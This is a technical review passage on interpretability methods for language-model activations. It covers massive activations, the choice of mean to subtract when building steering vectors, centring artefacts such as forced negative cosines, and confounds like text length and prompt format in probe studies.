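The best-understood source of a constant vector is a small number of very large values, called massive activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition from an earlier study, which requires the largest value in a model's activations to exceed 100 and to be at least 1,000 times the median. In some Gemma-3 models the largest values exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format. Massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates and at a few tokens, typically the first one, punctuation marks, and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

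*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao et al., 2025) traced these values in LLaMA2-7B to the feed-forward network of the second layer. This network computes two projections of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, coordinate by coordinate. A few unusually large weights make both projections large for certain tokens, and their product can reach a thousand times the average. A final set of weights, which also contains extreme values, then writes the product mainly into coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the values persist through the middle of the model until the last layers gradually cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

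In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen3-4B, where the jump happens in layer 7. Before that, the first token's activation is about as long as the others. In layer 7, the normalisation step before the feed-forward network gives the first token a larger output than the rest, and the network then amplifies it by a factor of several hundred. The paper reports one such layer in models of various sizes and families. But Owen and colleagues describe Phi-2 and OPT as building up their massive activations gradually, and found several separate increases in Falcon-2-11B.

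These values hardly depend on the text, partly because the first token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself. If every text begins with the same start marker, the activation at that marker is therefore identical for all texts at every layer.

Qwen3-4B has no start marker, so its first token differs from text to text. Shi and colleagues still found that, after layer 7, the first token's activation had nearly the same direction for every input they compared. When a few coordinates are huge, the others have little effect on a vector's direction. For example, the cosine between (8000, 5) and (8000, −5) rounds to 1.000, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs.

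Owen and colleagues tested whether massive activations are constant by replacing them with averages from other texts. They used one average for the first position and another for later positions, because the activations differ in size between the two. In nearly every case, the models predicted almost exactly as well as before, but setting the same values to zero ruined some models.

The reason training produces such values is less certain. An and colleagues attribute them to softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so an attention component must assign its full weight even when it has nothing useful to add. A token with a massive activation attracts attention strongly but has a small value vector (the vector that attention copies to other tokens), so attending to it changes little. After comparing five versions of the attention formula, An and colleagues concluded that the massive values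 substitute for a scaling factor that ordinary attention lacks. However, softmax alone is not sufficient to produce them, since Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, which also uses softmax attention.

A massive activation at the first token can affect other tokens without appearing in their coordinates. Many tokens attend heavily to the first one and receive a copy of its value vector. The study that Owen and colleagues build on found these contributions to be nearly identical across tokens, so they act like a constant that the model adds to every token. This could produce part of b even far from the start of the text, although the value vectors are small, which limits how large that part can be.

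### What happens when the first token enters the average

Averaging over all tokens of a text includes the massive activation directly in the result. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared related and unrelated word pairs in several small and mid-sized models. In the left-to-right models, averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair, including random ones. Leaving out the first token removed the problem. The source is a debugging remark in a single-author preprint, with no table of results, but the finding is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

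Suppose the first token's activation has length M and points the same way in every text, and the other T − 1 activations have length m and point in unrelated directions. Averaging divides everything by T. The first token then contributes M/T, and the others together contribute about $m\sqrt{T-1}/T$. The ratio r in the earlier cosine formula is therefore

$$r = \frac{m\sqrt{T-1}}{M}$$

With M = 1,000 and m = 10, the cosine between two texts is 0.9999 when each has two tokens, 0.999 when each has ten, and 0.98 when each has 200. Longer texts dilute the first token's contribution only slowly because the other tokens' activations partly cancel one another.

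The first token's contribution also depends on the length of the text. In this example it is 10 for a text of 100 tokens and 5 for a text of 200. If the sad stories in a dataset are longer than the joyful ones, the two class means contain different amounts of the same vector, so their difference contains some of it. Starting the average at the 50th token, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, avoids this.

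The same effect can appear in the activations of a single word if that word comes first. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, recorded the activations of target words in complete sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components accounted for 90% or 95% of the variance. The variance was not concentrated this way in Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2. The largest activation value was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, although Owen and colleagues found massive activations in smaller Llama 3 models.

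Start markers may explain the pattern, though Li and Subramani did not test this. The standard tokenizers for GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia don't add a start marker, so a target word that opens a sentence occupies the first position. The Llama and Gemma tokenizers add one, so no target word can be first. OLMo-2 also fits this explanation, because Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in it. If one target word in 20 opened its sentence and had a value of 8,000 in one coordinate, while the other words had values near zero there, that coordinate would have a standard deviation of about 1,700 and would dominate the first component.

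### The part that comes from the texts

Massive activations appear regardless of the text, but other parts of the shared component exist only because a researcher chose similar texts. We can write $b = b_{\text{model}} + b_{\text{data}}$, where $b_{\text{model}}$ would appear with any ordinary text and $b_{\text{data}}$ depends on the dataset. A shared prompt template contributes to $b_{\text{data}}$. If every text ends with the same word, the activations at that word all start from the same embedding, and attention then adds information from the preceding tokens, much of which is also the same across texts.

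Two studies of Mistral-7B suggest roughly how much of the shared component can come from what the prompts have in common. Vectors from Robbani's nearly identical prompts had a median cosine of 0.90, while those from Schulte and Rügamer's Wikipedia prompts averaged about 0.2. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and their prompts differ in both topic and wording, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the template from that of the topic. Still, most of the similarity among Robbani's vectors seems to come from what the prompts had in common, since cosines between varied texts are much lower in this model.

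Viswanathan and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between tokens of the same prompt increases through Llama's layers. Schulte and Rügamer later found that it stays roughly constant between the last tokens of different prompts. They attribute the difference to shared context, since the tokens of one prompt are updated together and influenced by the same words. The same mechanism should make activations from separate prompts more alike when the prompts repeat a long instruction, although neither study tested this.

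Chat formats probably have a similar effect when researchers read activations at the formatting tokens before the model's reply, because the token and the format around it are the same in every example. Part of the shared component there is specific to that format, so an average over plain text would not contain that part.

Genre and language can also create a shared component through vocabulary. An average over all tokens in a text gives the greatest weight to the most common words, and English texts share most of these. This matters most near the input, because Adler and colleagues found that token identity explains far less of the variance in GPT-2's later layers. In later layers, genre would have to act mainly through context, such as the past tense and dialogue typical of stories.

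Whether genre belongs to the shared component depends on which classes a study compares. If every class consists of stories, the activations associated with storytelling appear in all the class means and form part of b. If the sad texts are stories and the joyful ones are news reports, those activations become part of the difference between the classes and can be mistaken for a representation of mood.

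## What does subtracting a mean recover, and which mean should be subtracted?

When every class consists of stories, the activations associated with storytelling disappear only if the subtracted mean contains them. The average of ordinary web text contains little storytelling, so subtracting it leaves most of that component in every class vector. The average of the stories themselves contains all of it. The forum user ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, writes the mean activation for sports stories as

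$$x_{\text{sports}} = \text{sports} + \text{stories} + \text{centre}$$

where "centre" is the mean over generic text. Subtracting the centre leaves sports + stories, and subtracting the mean over stories of many themes leaves only sports.

The post illustrates this with the vocabulary items that have the largest dot products with each vector in GPT-2 XL. Subtracting the centre gave a sports list with "swirling", "clenched" and "pounding", which suit a dramatic story, while subtracting the story mean gave one with "applause", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The choice of layer may partly explain this contrast. The post gives layer 29 for its examples, but the later paper by Jorgensen and colleagues prints the "swirling" list for layer 1. The paper's layer 29 list, made by subtracting the same kind of mean, already contains "victorious" and "cheering".

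Researchers mostly choose among four references. In the table, $b_{\text{model}}$ and $b_{\text{data}}$ are the parts of the shared component that come from the model and from the dataset.

| Reference | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of generic text | $b_{\text{model}}$ | $\delta_c$ and most of $b_{\text{data}}$, such as genre and format |
| Grand mean over the classes | $b_{\text{model}}$ and $b_{\text{data}}$ | $\delta_c$ minus the average of all the class-specific parts |
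| Mean of neutral texts of the same kind | $b_{\text{model}}$ and whatever the neutral texts share with the classes | $\delta_c$ and whatever all the classes have but neutral texts lack |
| Matched counterpart (same scenario, different label) | $b_{\text{model}}$, $b_{\text{data}}$ and the scenario | $\delta_c$ minus the counterpart's class-specific part |

For emotions, the feature that all the classes share and neutral texts lack might be emotional language in general. Subtracting a counterpart with the opposite label adds its own effect. As ojorgensen points out, "love" minus "hate" pushes a model towards love and also away from hate. These are two separate effects unless love and hate are opposite ends of one direction.

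### Generic text as the reference

Jorgensen and colleagues ran the first substantial test of mean subtraction for steering. Their algorithm averages a model's activations over a target dataset, subtracts the average over a sample of training text, and adds a multiple of the difference to the activation at the last token. The training sample was 200 web texts, each shorter than 500 tokens, from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

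The raw genre vectors described earlier, whose top words were identical, came from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. The shared component was less dominant at layer 40, where "enchanted" was sixth on the raw fantasy list, and at layer 1, where the raw lists for the three genres differed. When the researchers added centred genre vectors to GPT-2 Small in the middle of a story, words typical of the target genre became more frequent and words typical of the original genre became rarer. They compared the steered text only with unsteered text, so the experiment shows that centred vectors work, but not that centring helped.

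Their toxicity experiment did include an uncentred version. The researchers had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments, and tuned each method separately. A vector made from several hundred short "loving" texts produced less toxic and more positive continuations when it was centred than when it was not. The centred vector also did better than "Love" minus "Hate", but the latter was made from only two words, so the result does not show that generic text is a better reference than text expressing the opposite.

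In the third experiment, the one on GPT-J described earlier, centring raised average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15 but did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that centring helps most where activations are most anisotropic, but the differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict the gains. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that raw averages steer badly because they contain b, since a larger b should then do more harm. Another possible explanation is that the raw average is longer than the centred one, so the same multiplier gives a stronger push.

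Postmus and Abreu (2024) largely ruled out that second explanation in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*. They repeated the GPT-J experiment with the same kind of generic mean, but searched for the best layer and strength for each method.

| Task | Raw average | Centred average |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% |
| Capitalising a word | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% |
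| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% |

The average score over these five tasks rose from 46.9% to 61.5%, so centring still helps after tuning. Postmus and Abreu also steered with conceptors, matrices that rescale an activation along the directions typical of a task. On capitals, a conceptor without centring reached 81.6%, well above the centred average, so b was only part of the problem. Centring raised the conceptor's score on capitals to 85.3% but slightly lowered its score on capitalisation.

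The generic mean also matched these task vectors only roughly, because it covered every token of ordinary web text, while the task vectors came from the colon at the end of prompts such as "hot:cold, old:". Subtracting it leaves whatever is specific to colons and to lists of word pairs. Subtracting the average over all the tasks' prompts would remove that part, but neither study reports trying this. In a model with massive activations, the mismatch can do harm because an average over all tokens includes the extreme values at the first token. A vector read at the last token lacks these values, so subtracting the generic mean adds them with the opposite sign. Averaging both sets of texts over the same kind of token position avoids this.

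### The grand mean and the average of the other classes

When a study has several classes of similar texts, the mean to subtract can be computed from the classes themselves. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated Sofroniew and colleagues' study of 171 emotions on Google's open model Gemma 2 27B and subtracted the grand mean from each emotion's mean. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) studied eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models and subtracted the average of the other seven emotions from each emotion's mean.

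These two methods give the same direction. Let $m$ be the grand mean of K class means. The other K − 1 means add up to $Km - \mu_c$, so

$$\mu_c - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq c}\mu_k = \mu_c - \frac{Km-\mu_c}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(\mu_c - m)$$

Including a class in its own reference mean therefore only shortens the resulting vector, by the same factor for every class. Cosines and principal directions stay the same. Researchers need to adjust the steering strength by that factor unless they first scale each vector to a fixed length, as Khan and colleagues did. With two classes the factor is 2, since the difference of means is twice as long as the vector from the midpoint to either mean.

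Neither version of mean subtraction removes a component whose amount varies from text to text. Khan and colleagues scored held-out comments by their projection onto each emotion vector. In the smaller model, the AUC averaged over layers and emotions was 0.616, and it rose to 0.883 after they also projected out a direction found in neutral comments.

### Why centred classes look like opposites

Centred class means always add up to zero, because the K means add up to $Km$ and centring subtracts $m$ K times. So if a study has only two classes, such as "grief" and "sadness", their centred means point in exactly opposite directions, however similar the model's activations for them are.

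The same constraint produces the cosine of −1/(K − 1) mentioned earlier for larger sets. If K class means are all equally far from one another, their centred versions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ have the same length L and the same pairwise cosine $\rho$. Taking the dot product of $u_1$ with the sum of all of them gives

$$0 = u_1\cdot(u_1+\dots+u_K) = L^2 + (K-1)\,\rho L^2, \qquad \text{so}\quad \rho = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

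| Number of classes K | Factor K/(K − 1) | Cosine between equidistant classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | 1.143 | −0.143 |
| 171 | 1.006 | −0.006 |

In a study of eight emotions, a cosine of −0.14 between the centred vectors for joy and anger means only that the two are about as far apart as a typical pair. Because the centred vectors sum to zero, any one of them follows from the others, so the eight span at most seven dimensions. Khan and colleagues therefore compared their eight emotion directions with random seven-dimensional subspaces.

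With 171 classes, the artefact is as small as −0.006 only if the classes are roughly equidistant. Suppose half of them are pleasant emotions, each with mean b + p, and half are unpleasant emotions, each with mean b + q, where p and q are perpendicular and equally long. The grand mean is b + (p + q)/2. After centring, every pleasant emotion becomes (p − q)/2 and every unpleasant one becomes (q − p)/2, so the cosine between a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion is −1, however many emotions there are. Real emotions are less uniform, but they fall into pleasant and unpleasant groups. The negative cosine that Sofroniew and colleagues found between joy and sadness is therefore weak evidence that the model represents them as opposites rather than as two unrelated departures from ordinary text.

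Subtracting the mean of neutral stories can separate these cases. If that mean is close to b, the subtraction leaves p and q, whose cosine is 0. True opposites would keep a negative cosine, and two emotions that mainly share emotional language would have a positive one. The neutral texts need to be the same kind of text as the emotional ones. Van der Ben and colleagues used 40 neutral stories, though they projected out directions instead of subtracting a mean. Hollowell's neutral texts were dialogues, and subtracting their mean from the means of stories would leave a storytelling component in every emotion vector and raise all the cosines.

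*The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses* (Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues, 2013) describes the same artefact in brain imaging. The researchers simulated the responses of 100 small brain regions to faces and houses in two runs. Responses to faces correlated at 0.7 between runs. All other correlations were 0.3, as if faces and houses shared a common pattern but houses had no pattern of their own. After the researchers subtracted the mean within each run, faces and houses were perfectly anti-correlated within a run. Between runs, houses correlated with houses as strongly as faces did with faces. The simulation's settings imply a between-run correlation of about 0.29 for both, and about −0.29 for faces with houses. Houses now seemed to have a reliable pattern, but it was the face pattern with its sign reversed, introduced by subtracting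 the mean.

Garrido and colleagues recommend working with the original correlations in most cases, but make an exception for data in which all conditions are extremely similar. Their general advice does not transfer well to language models, where raw cosines near 1 can hide almost all differences. Their warning against reading negative correlations as opposition still applies in full. Centring does not affect conclusions about whether two classes can be told apart, because it leaves distances unchanged.

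### Unequal class sizes and the choice of classes

When classes differ in size, the grand mean can be either the average of the class means, which gives every class the same weight, or the average over all texts, which lies closer to the larger classes. Khan and colleagues weighted the classes equally for their 7,417 labelled comments.

With two classes, the choice of mean affects only the lengths of the centred vectors. If there are 900 joyful texts and 100 sad ones, the average over all texts is nine times as close to the joyful mean as to the sad one. The centred vectors still point in opposite directions, but the sad one is nine times as long, so steering with both at the same multiplier would make sadness seem much easier to induce.

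With three or more classes, the choice of mean also changes the directions. Suppose three classes have class-specific parts that are perpendicular and equally long, so every pair differs equally. Subtracting the equally weighted average of the three classes gives every pair a cosine of −0.5. If the first class has 80% of the texts and the others have 10% each, subtracting the average over all texts gives the two small classes a cosine of 0.32 with each other and −0.81 with the large class. The small classes look related because the subtraction adds −0.8 times the first class's specific part to both.

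The identity for "the other classes" still holds when classes differ in size, provided both averages use the same weighting. If N is the total number of texts and $n_c$ the number in class c, then the difference between the class mean and the average of all other texts equals $N/(N-n_c)$ times the difference between the class mean and the average of all texts. The factor now differs between classes, but each class's vector has the same direction whichever average is subtracted.

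Adding a class changes the grand mean and so changes every centred vector. With K classes at first, the grand mean moves by

$$m' - m = \frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - m}{K+1}$$

and every old vector shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Joy and sadness have a cosine of −1 on their own and −0.5 once an equidistant third emotion joins them, although nothing in the model has changed. Dropping a class has the reverse effect.

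Adding a very different class can bring back the shared component that centring was meant to remove. Suppose eight equidistant emotions have centred vectors of length 1, and Python code is added as a ninth class at a distance of 10 from their mean, in a direction perpendicular to all of them. Centring again gives every emotion vector the same extra component of length 1.11, which raises the cosine between any two emotions from −0.14 to 0.49. Cosines are therefore comparable only between studies that used similar sets of classes. Hollowell kept the original list of 171 emotions, and the first principal component accounted for 26.7% of the variance, close to the original result.

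### Matched scenarios

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used matched texts to separate emotion from subject matter. They wrote 160 neutral scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and instructed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to each of the 480 descriptions with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust in turn. They recorded the activation at the last token of each input and subtracted the mean activation for the same description across the six emotions. Then they averaged the results for each emotion and subtracted the overall mean.

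Removing the scenario first sounds stricter than subtracting a grand mean, but for class means it makes no difference when the design is complete. Let $x_{s,e}$ be the activation for description s with emotion e, let $\bar x_s$ be the mean of the six versions, and let S be the number of descriptions. Then

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(x_{s,e}-\bar x_s) = \mu_e - m$$

Wang and colleagues kept only the responses that expressed the requested emotion, but these made up 98.85% of all responses, so their vectors must be very close to ordinary grand-mean vectors. The same holds for Hollowell's design, which has 12 stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics.

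The benefit comes mainly from the choice of texts. If the joyful stories are about weddings and the sad ones about funerals, their means differ in subject as well as mood, and subtracting the grand mean does not remove the difference in subject. When every emotion appears with every subject, differences in subject cancel in the means. Subtracting scenario means still helps when some combinations are missing, and it removes much of the scatter when single texts are compared.

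Wang and colleagues tested the vectors by replacing the emotion instruction with a vector added at layers 11 to 20. The model expressed the intended emotion in 91.22% of cases on new scenarios, compared with 98.96% when they instructed it directly. Another language model judged the responses, with manual checks. The vectors work, but the experiment didn't compare them with vectors built from another reference, so it doesn't show how much the matching contributed. The six inputs also differed in the emotion that the instruction named. A linear probe separated the emotions perfectly at the first layer, which suggests that the vectors partly reflect the wording of the instruction, at least early in the model.

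Wang and colleagues treat the mean of the six emotions as a neutral baseline and cite the success of steering as support. This is weak support, because steering could also succeed with a baseline that is far from neutral. Four of the six emotions are unpleasant. If these four share a component u that the other two lack, the baseline contains two-thirds of u. Subtracting it leaves −2/3 of u in the happiness vector and only 1/3 of u in the anger vector. Adding the happiness vector would then push the model away from unpleasant emotions in general, and might well produce text that a judge labels happy.

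### When the mean contains the signal

The mean of the six versions of a scenario is useful because it contains what they share, which is the scenario. Likewise, an average over texts that share a label contains the label. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested this on DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences. For each sentence, they computed a syntax average from the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "A clever fox hid behind a bush" for "The weary traveler stopped at an inn". They computed a meaning average from translations of the sentence into six languages.

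The researchers then projected the direction of one of these averages out of each sentence's activation. They measured how well a linear classifier could still identify the sentence's grammatical pattern, and how often the sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest neighbors by cosine similarity. Each score is the highest across all layers.

| Direction removed | Grammatical pattern identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
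|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A randomly chosen syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's own meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| A randomly chosen meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The random averages control for b. Every raw average contains b, so projecting out any of them also removes the part of the activation along b. Only projecting out the matching average caused a large loss, so the loss must come from something specific to that average. The result is not circular, because the averages never included the sentence itself. The effect on meaning was only partial, either because six translations give an imperfect average or because much of the meaning lies in other directions.

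Subtracting the wrong mean can accidentally delete a signal. Suppose that all the honest answers in a study come from one dataset and all the deceptive answers from another. Centring each dataset separately, perhaps to remove differences in format, moves both class means to zero and removes the whole difference between them. Centring both datasets on one common mean keeps the difference, which then also includes any effect of format. Separating honesty from format requires honest and deceptive answers in the same format. Including some texts from the class in a general reference set does much less harm. If a fraction f of the reference texts is typical of the class, subtracting the reference mean gives a vector that is shorter by that fraction but has the same direction.

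Acevedo and colleagues projected out the averages because subtracting them can create similarity that was not there. They show this with a sentence, its English paraphrase and its Spanish translation. In the early layers, the English activations have almost no component along the Spanish activation, so projecting out the Spanish activation changes them very little. But subtracting it from both English activations makes them look very similar. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Subtracting (0, 0, 3) from each gives (1, 0, −3) and (0, 1, −3), which have a cosine of 0.9.

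## Why can differences between classes still share a direction?

Subtracting one class mean from another cancels only what both contain in equal amounts. A constant vector b always cancels, but a direction that is common to all texts and stronger in some than in others may not. Let $u$ be such a direction, with length 1, and let $a_i$ be its strength in the i-th text. An activation from class c is then

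$$x_{c,i} = b + a_i u + \delta_c + v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the text's scatter, which cancels in a large average. The difference between two class means is then

$$\mu_1-\mu_2 = (\bar a_1-\bar a_2)\,u + (\delta_1-\delta_2)$$

where $\bar a_c$ is the average strength in class c. Unless the two averages are equal, some of $u$ stays in the difference. Directions for unrelated concepts can therefore have a high cosine because each of them contains some of $u$.

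### Unequal strengths by chance

Even if the classes have no effect on the strength, two finite samples rarely have the same average strength. If the strength has standard deviation σ and each class has n texts, the gap between the two averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With σ = 10 and n = 100, this is 1.41, which is also the length of the real difference between the class means in the running example. A typical difference of means would then contain as much of $u$ as of the real contrast. Shrinking the gap to a tenth of this size takes 100 times as many texts.

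If two unrelated contrasts, built from separate texts, each contain a leftover of this size, their cosine is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. The average cosine over many such pairs is then near zero, even though the vectors share a direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports cosines that would fit this pattern, using vectors for 500 words in Gemma3-27B. Each vector came from a single prompt ("Tell me about" and the word) minus the average over 100 other words. The cosines averaged 0.032, but their standard deviation was 0.281, about 20 times what random directions in 5,376 dimensions would give. Groups of related words may also explain the spread, since 450 of the words came from 20 categories.

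When several contrasts use the same baseline, the shared term pushes their cosines in the positive direction. Suppose a study subtracts one neutral mean from the means for anger and happiness, and all three class-specific parts are perpendicular and have length 1. Both differences contain $-\delta_{\text{neutral}}$, so their dot product is 1. Each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. The two emotions would therefore look moderately similar even though their class-specific parts are perpendicular.

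### A difference in length that looks like a difference in class

Text length can be a confound, a property that differs between the classes but isn't the one under study. It matters whenever an average over all tokens includes the first token's massive activation, because that activation contributes less to the average as the text gets longer. Suppose this activation has length 1,000 and points along $u$. If the sad stories have 20 tokens and the joyful ones have 30, the first token contributes 1,000/20 = 50 to each sad vector and 1,000/30 = 33.3 to each joyful one. The difference of means then contains 16.7 units of $u$ and only 1.41 units of mood.

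A cutoff of 42 on the projection onto $u$ would separate the two classes perfectly, although the projection only measures length. If a second study compares French texts of 20 tokens with English texts of 30, its difference vector has a cosine of 0.993 with the difference vector for mood. The cosine is −0.993 if the French texts are the longer ones.

The first token's contribution to a class mean depends on the average of 1/length, so matching the average length of the classes is not enough to equalize it. If every sad story has 25 tokens, the first token contributes 40 to the sad mean. If half the joyful stories have 10 tokens and half have 40, the average length is still 25, but the first token contributes 62.5 to the joyful mean. This gap is larger than before.

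*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) avoids the problem by averaging only over content tokens, which leaves out the first token. Another option is to match the texts in pairs, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did with 16 pairs of prompts that had the same style, length and topic. Both classes also need the same preprocessing. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models had massive activations only when the input began with a start marker. If a chat template adds that marker to only one class, and the average includes it, the difference of means contains almost the entire first-token contribution.

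Prompt format can be a confound in the same way. Studies of evaluation awareness often compare benchmark questions with ordinary chat, and so compare a rigid format with a loose one at the same time. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the two with four sets of prompts, covering both contexts in both formats. For example, one set consists of ordinary user requests that another model rewrote in benchmark format. If B and C stand for benchmark and casual format, and E and D for evaluation and deployment (ordinary use), the effect of context is

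$$\tfrac12\left[(\mu_{BE}-\mu_{BD})+(\mu_{CE}-\mu_{CD})\right]$$

Each bracket compares prompts in the same format, so the effect of format cancels. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports in its summary that probes trained on the usual comparison mainly tracked format, while a design that separated format from context recovered a genuine signal of context.

### Six "metacognitive" contrasts

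In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a strong common direction across six contrasts. They presented benchmark questions with short framings meant to change how a model regards itself or its task. The evaluation-awareness contrast paired "Your answer will be scored for correctness" with "A friend is asking you this casually". The other contrasts concerned the model's ability, the risk of errors, the effort to spend, the audience's expertise, and whether to answer strictly or explore freely. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, then computed a difference of means and trained a separate linear probe for each contrast.

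| Model | Variance of the six differences along the first component | Largest cosine between two probes (absolute value) | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91.6% | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | 0.04 (three contrasts only) | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.74 |

These numbers are not enough to conclude, as Li and colleagues do, that the first component is a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified", or that the nearly perpendicular probes are evidence of six independent internal states.

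Both prompts in every pair contain an added framing, so any effect that simply having a framing has on the activations should largely cancel in the difference between them. The effect could remain only if one framing in each pair produced more of it than the other, as in the varying-strength model, and the study provides no evidence of that.

Standard PCA would also not detect a signal present equally in all six differences, because it first subtracts the average of the vectors. The results suggest that the study used standard PCA. Six vectors span at most five dimensions once their average is subtracted, and the sixth component accounts for 0.0% of the variance in all four models with complete figures. If so, the first component is a direction along which the six differences vary, rather than one they share equally.

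One long vector is enough to produce such a component. Suppose the six differences are all perpendicular, five have length 1 and the sixth has length L. After centring, the first component's share of the variance is

$$\frac{5L^2+1}{5L^2+25}$$

This gives 68% when L is about 3.2 and 97% when L is about 12.5, even though no two vectors have anything in common. The vectors here could plausibly differ this much in length. In Qwen3-14B, replies were only 23% as long when the model was told to answer immediately as when it was told to take its time, while the evaluation framings hardly changed reply length. The first component might therefore be the direction for effort.

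The pairwise cosines of the six mean differences would help show whether they share a direction, but the study reports cosines only for the probes. Another check is to scale each difference to length 1 and compute the components without centring. If the six vectors were perpendicular, the first component would account for only 17% of their total squared length, so a much higher share would indicate real overlap. Such overlap could come from the framings, since most of the first ones ask for rigour or precision and most of the second ones are relaxed.

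The perpendicular probes are weak evidence of independence, since even random directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions. Probes that had learned nothing were also nearly perpendicular to the others. Llama-4's probe for audience expertise scored 0.43, below chance, and its cosines with the other five probes were all 0.00. Qwen3-0.6B's probe for strict or free answers scored exactly 0.50, and none of its cosines exceeded 0.05. Trained probes can also be perpendicular when the differences between class means are not, since training reduces the weight on directions that vary within the classes.

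Each probe also came from the layer where it worked best, so some of the cosines compare different layers. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), steering vectors from several datasets had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91, but a vector from a very early layer aligned with none of them. The early-layer vector still affected the model's behaviour on another dataset. A low cosine between vectors from different layers therefore doesn't mean that their effects are unrelated.

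The test sets for Qwen3-235B and Llama-4 appear to have been very small. The study describes 400 examples per contrast with a fifth held out, which would leave 80 for testing. But every probe accuracy printed for these two models is a multiple of one seventh (0.14, 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71, 0.86 or 1.00). This suggests seven test examples and, with the same split, about 28 for training. A perfect score on seven examples is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 65%. Random guessing gets at least five of seven right 23% of the time, and the paper reports the best of Llama-4's 48 layers, which makes a high score by chance more likely. With so few training examples in thousands of dimensions, many different probes fit the training data perfectly, so the direction of any one of them is poorly determined.

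Li and colleagues also applied the probes to a new set of factual questions, where accuracy for the two Qwen models averaged 81% or slightly less. The individual accuracies for these models are all multiples of one quarter. The new prompts used the same framings, however, so a probe that had learned only their wording could transfer just as well. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) tested the effect of wording directly and found that directions from two framings of one concept were far less similar than directions from two halves of the data with the same framing.

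In a final experiment, the researchers added all six probe directions at once. By their counts, behaviours shifted as predicted in 16 of 30 cases across the five models, about what coin flips would give. They emphasise the result for Qwen3-30B, where five of the six behaviours shifted as predicted.

### One coordinate in the negation directions

In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) show how a single coordinate can make differences of means look almost identical. They tested whether six open models represent negation the same way in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in negation, such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence without "not". They asked the model to translate each sentence and recorded the activation at a fixed point. The average difference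 within the pairs gave one negation direction per language.

In the Gemma models, one coordinate of these directions was hundreds or thousands of times larger than the median coordinate. Nguyen and colleagues set that coordinate to zero and recomputed the cosines.

| Model | Outlier's share of squared length | Mean cosine between languages | After zeroing the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
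| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |

In the two Qwen models and the Llama model, zeroing the largest coordinate changed the mean cosine by at most 0.002, and the values were between 0.657 and 0.677. With that coordinate zeroed, all six models had nearly the same mean cosine.

A short formula accounts for both the rise and the fall. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the outlier's shares of squared length in two directions, and let c be the cosine between the remaining coordinates. If the outlier has the same sign in both, the full cosine is

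$$\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}+\sqrt{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho_2)}\;c$$

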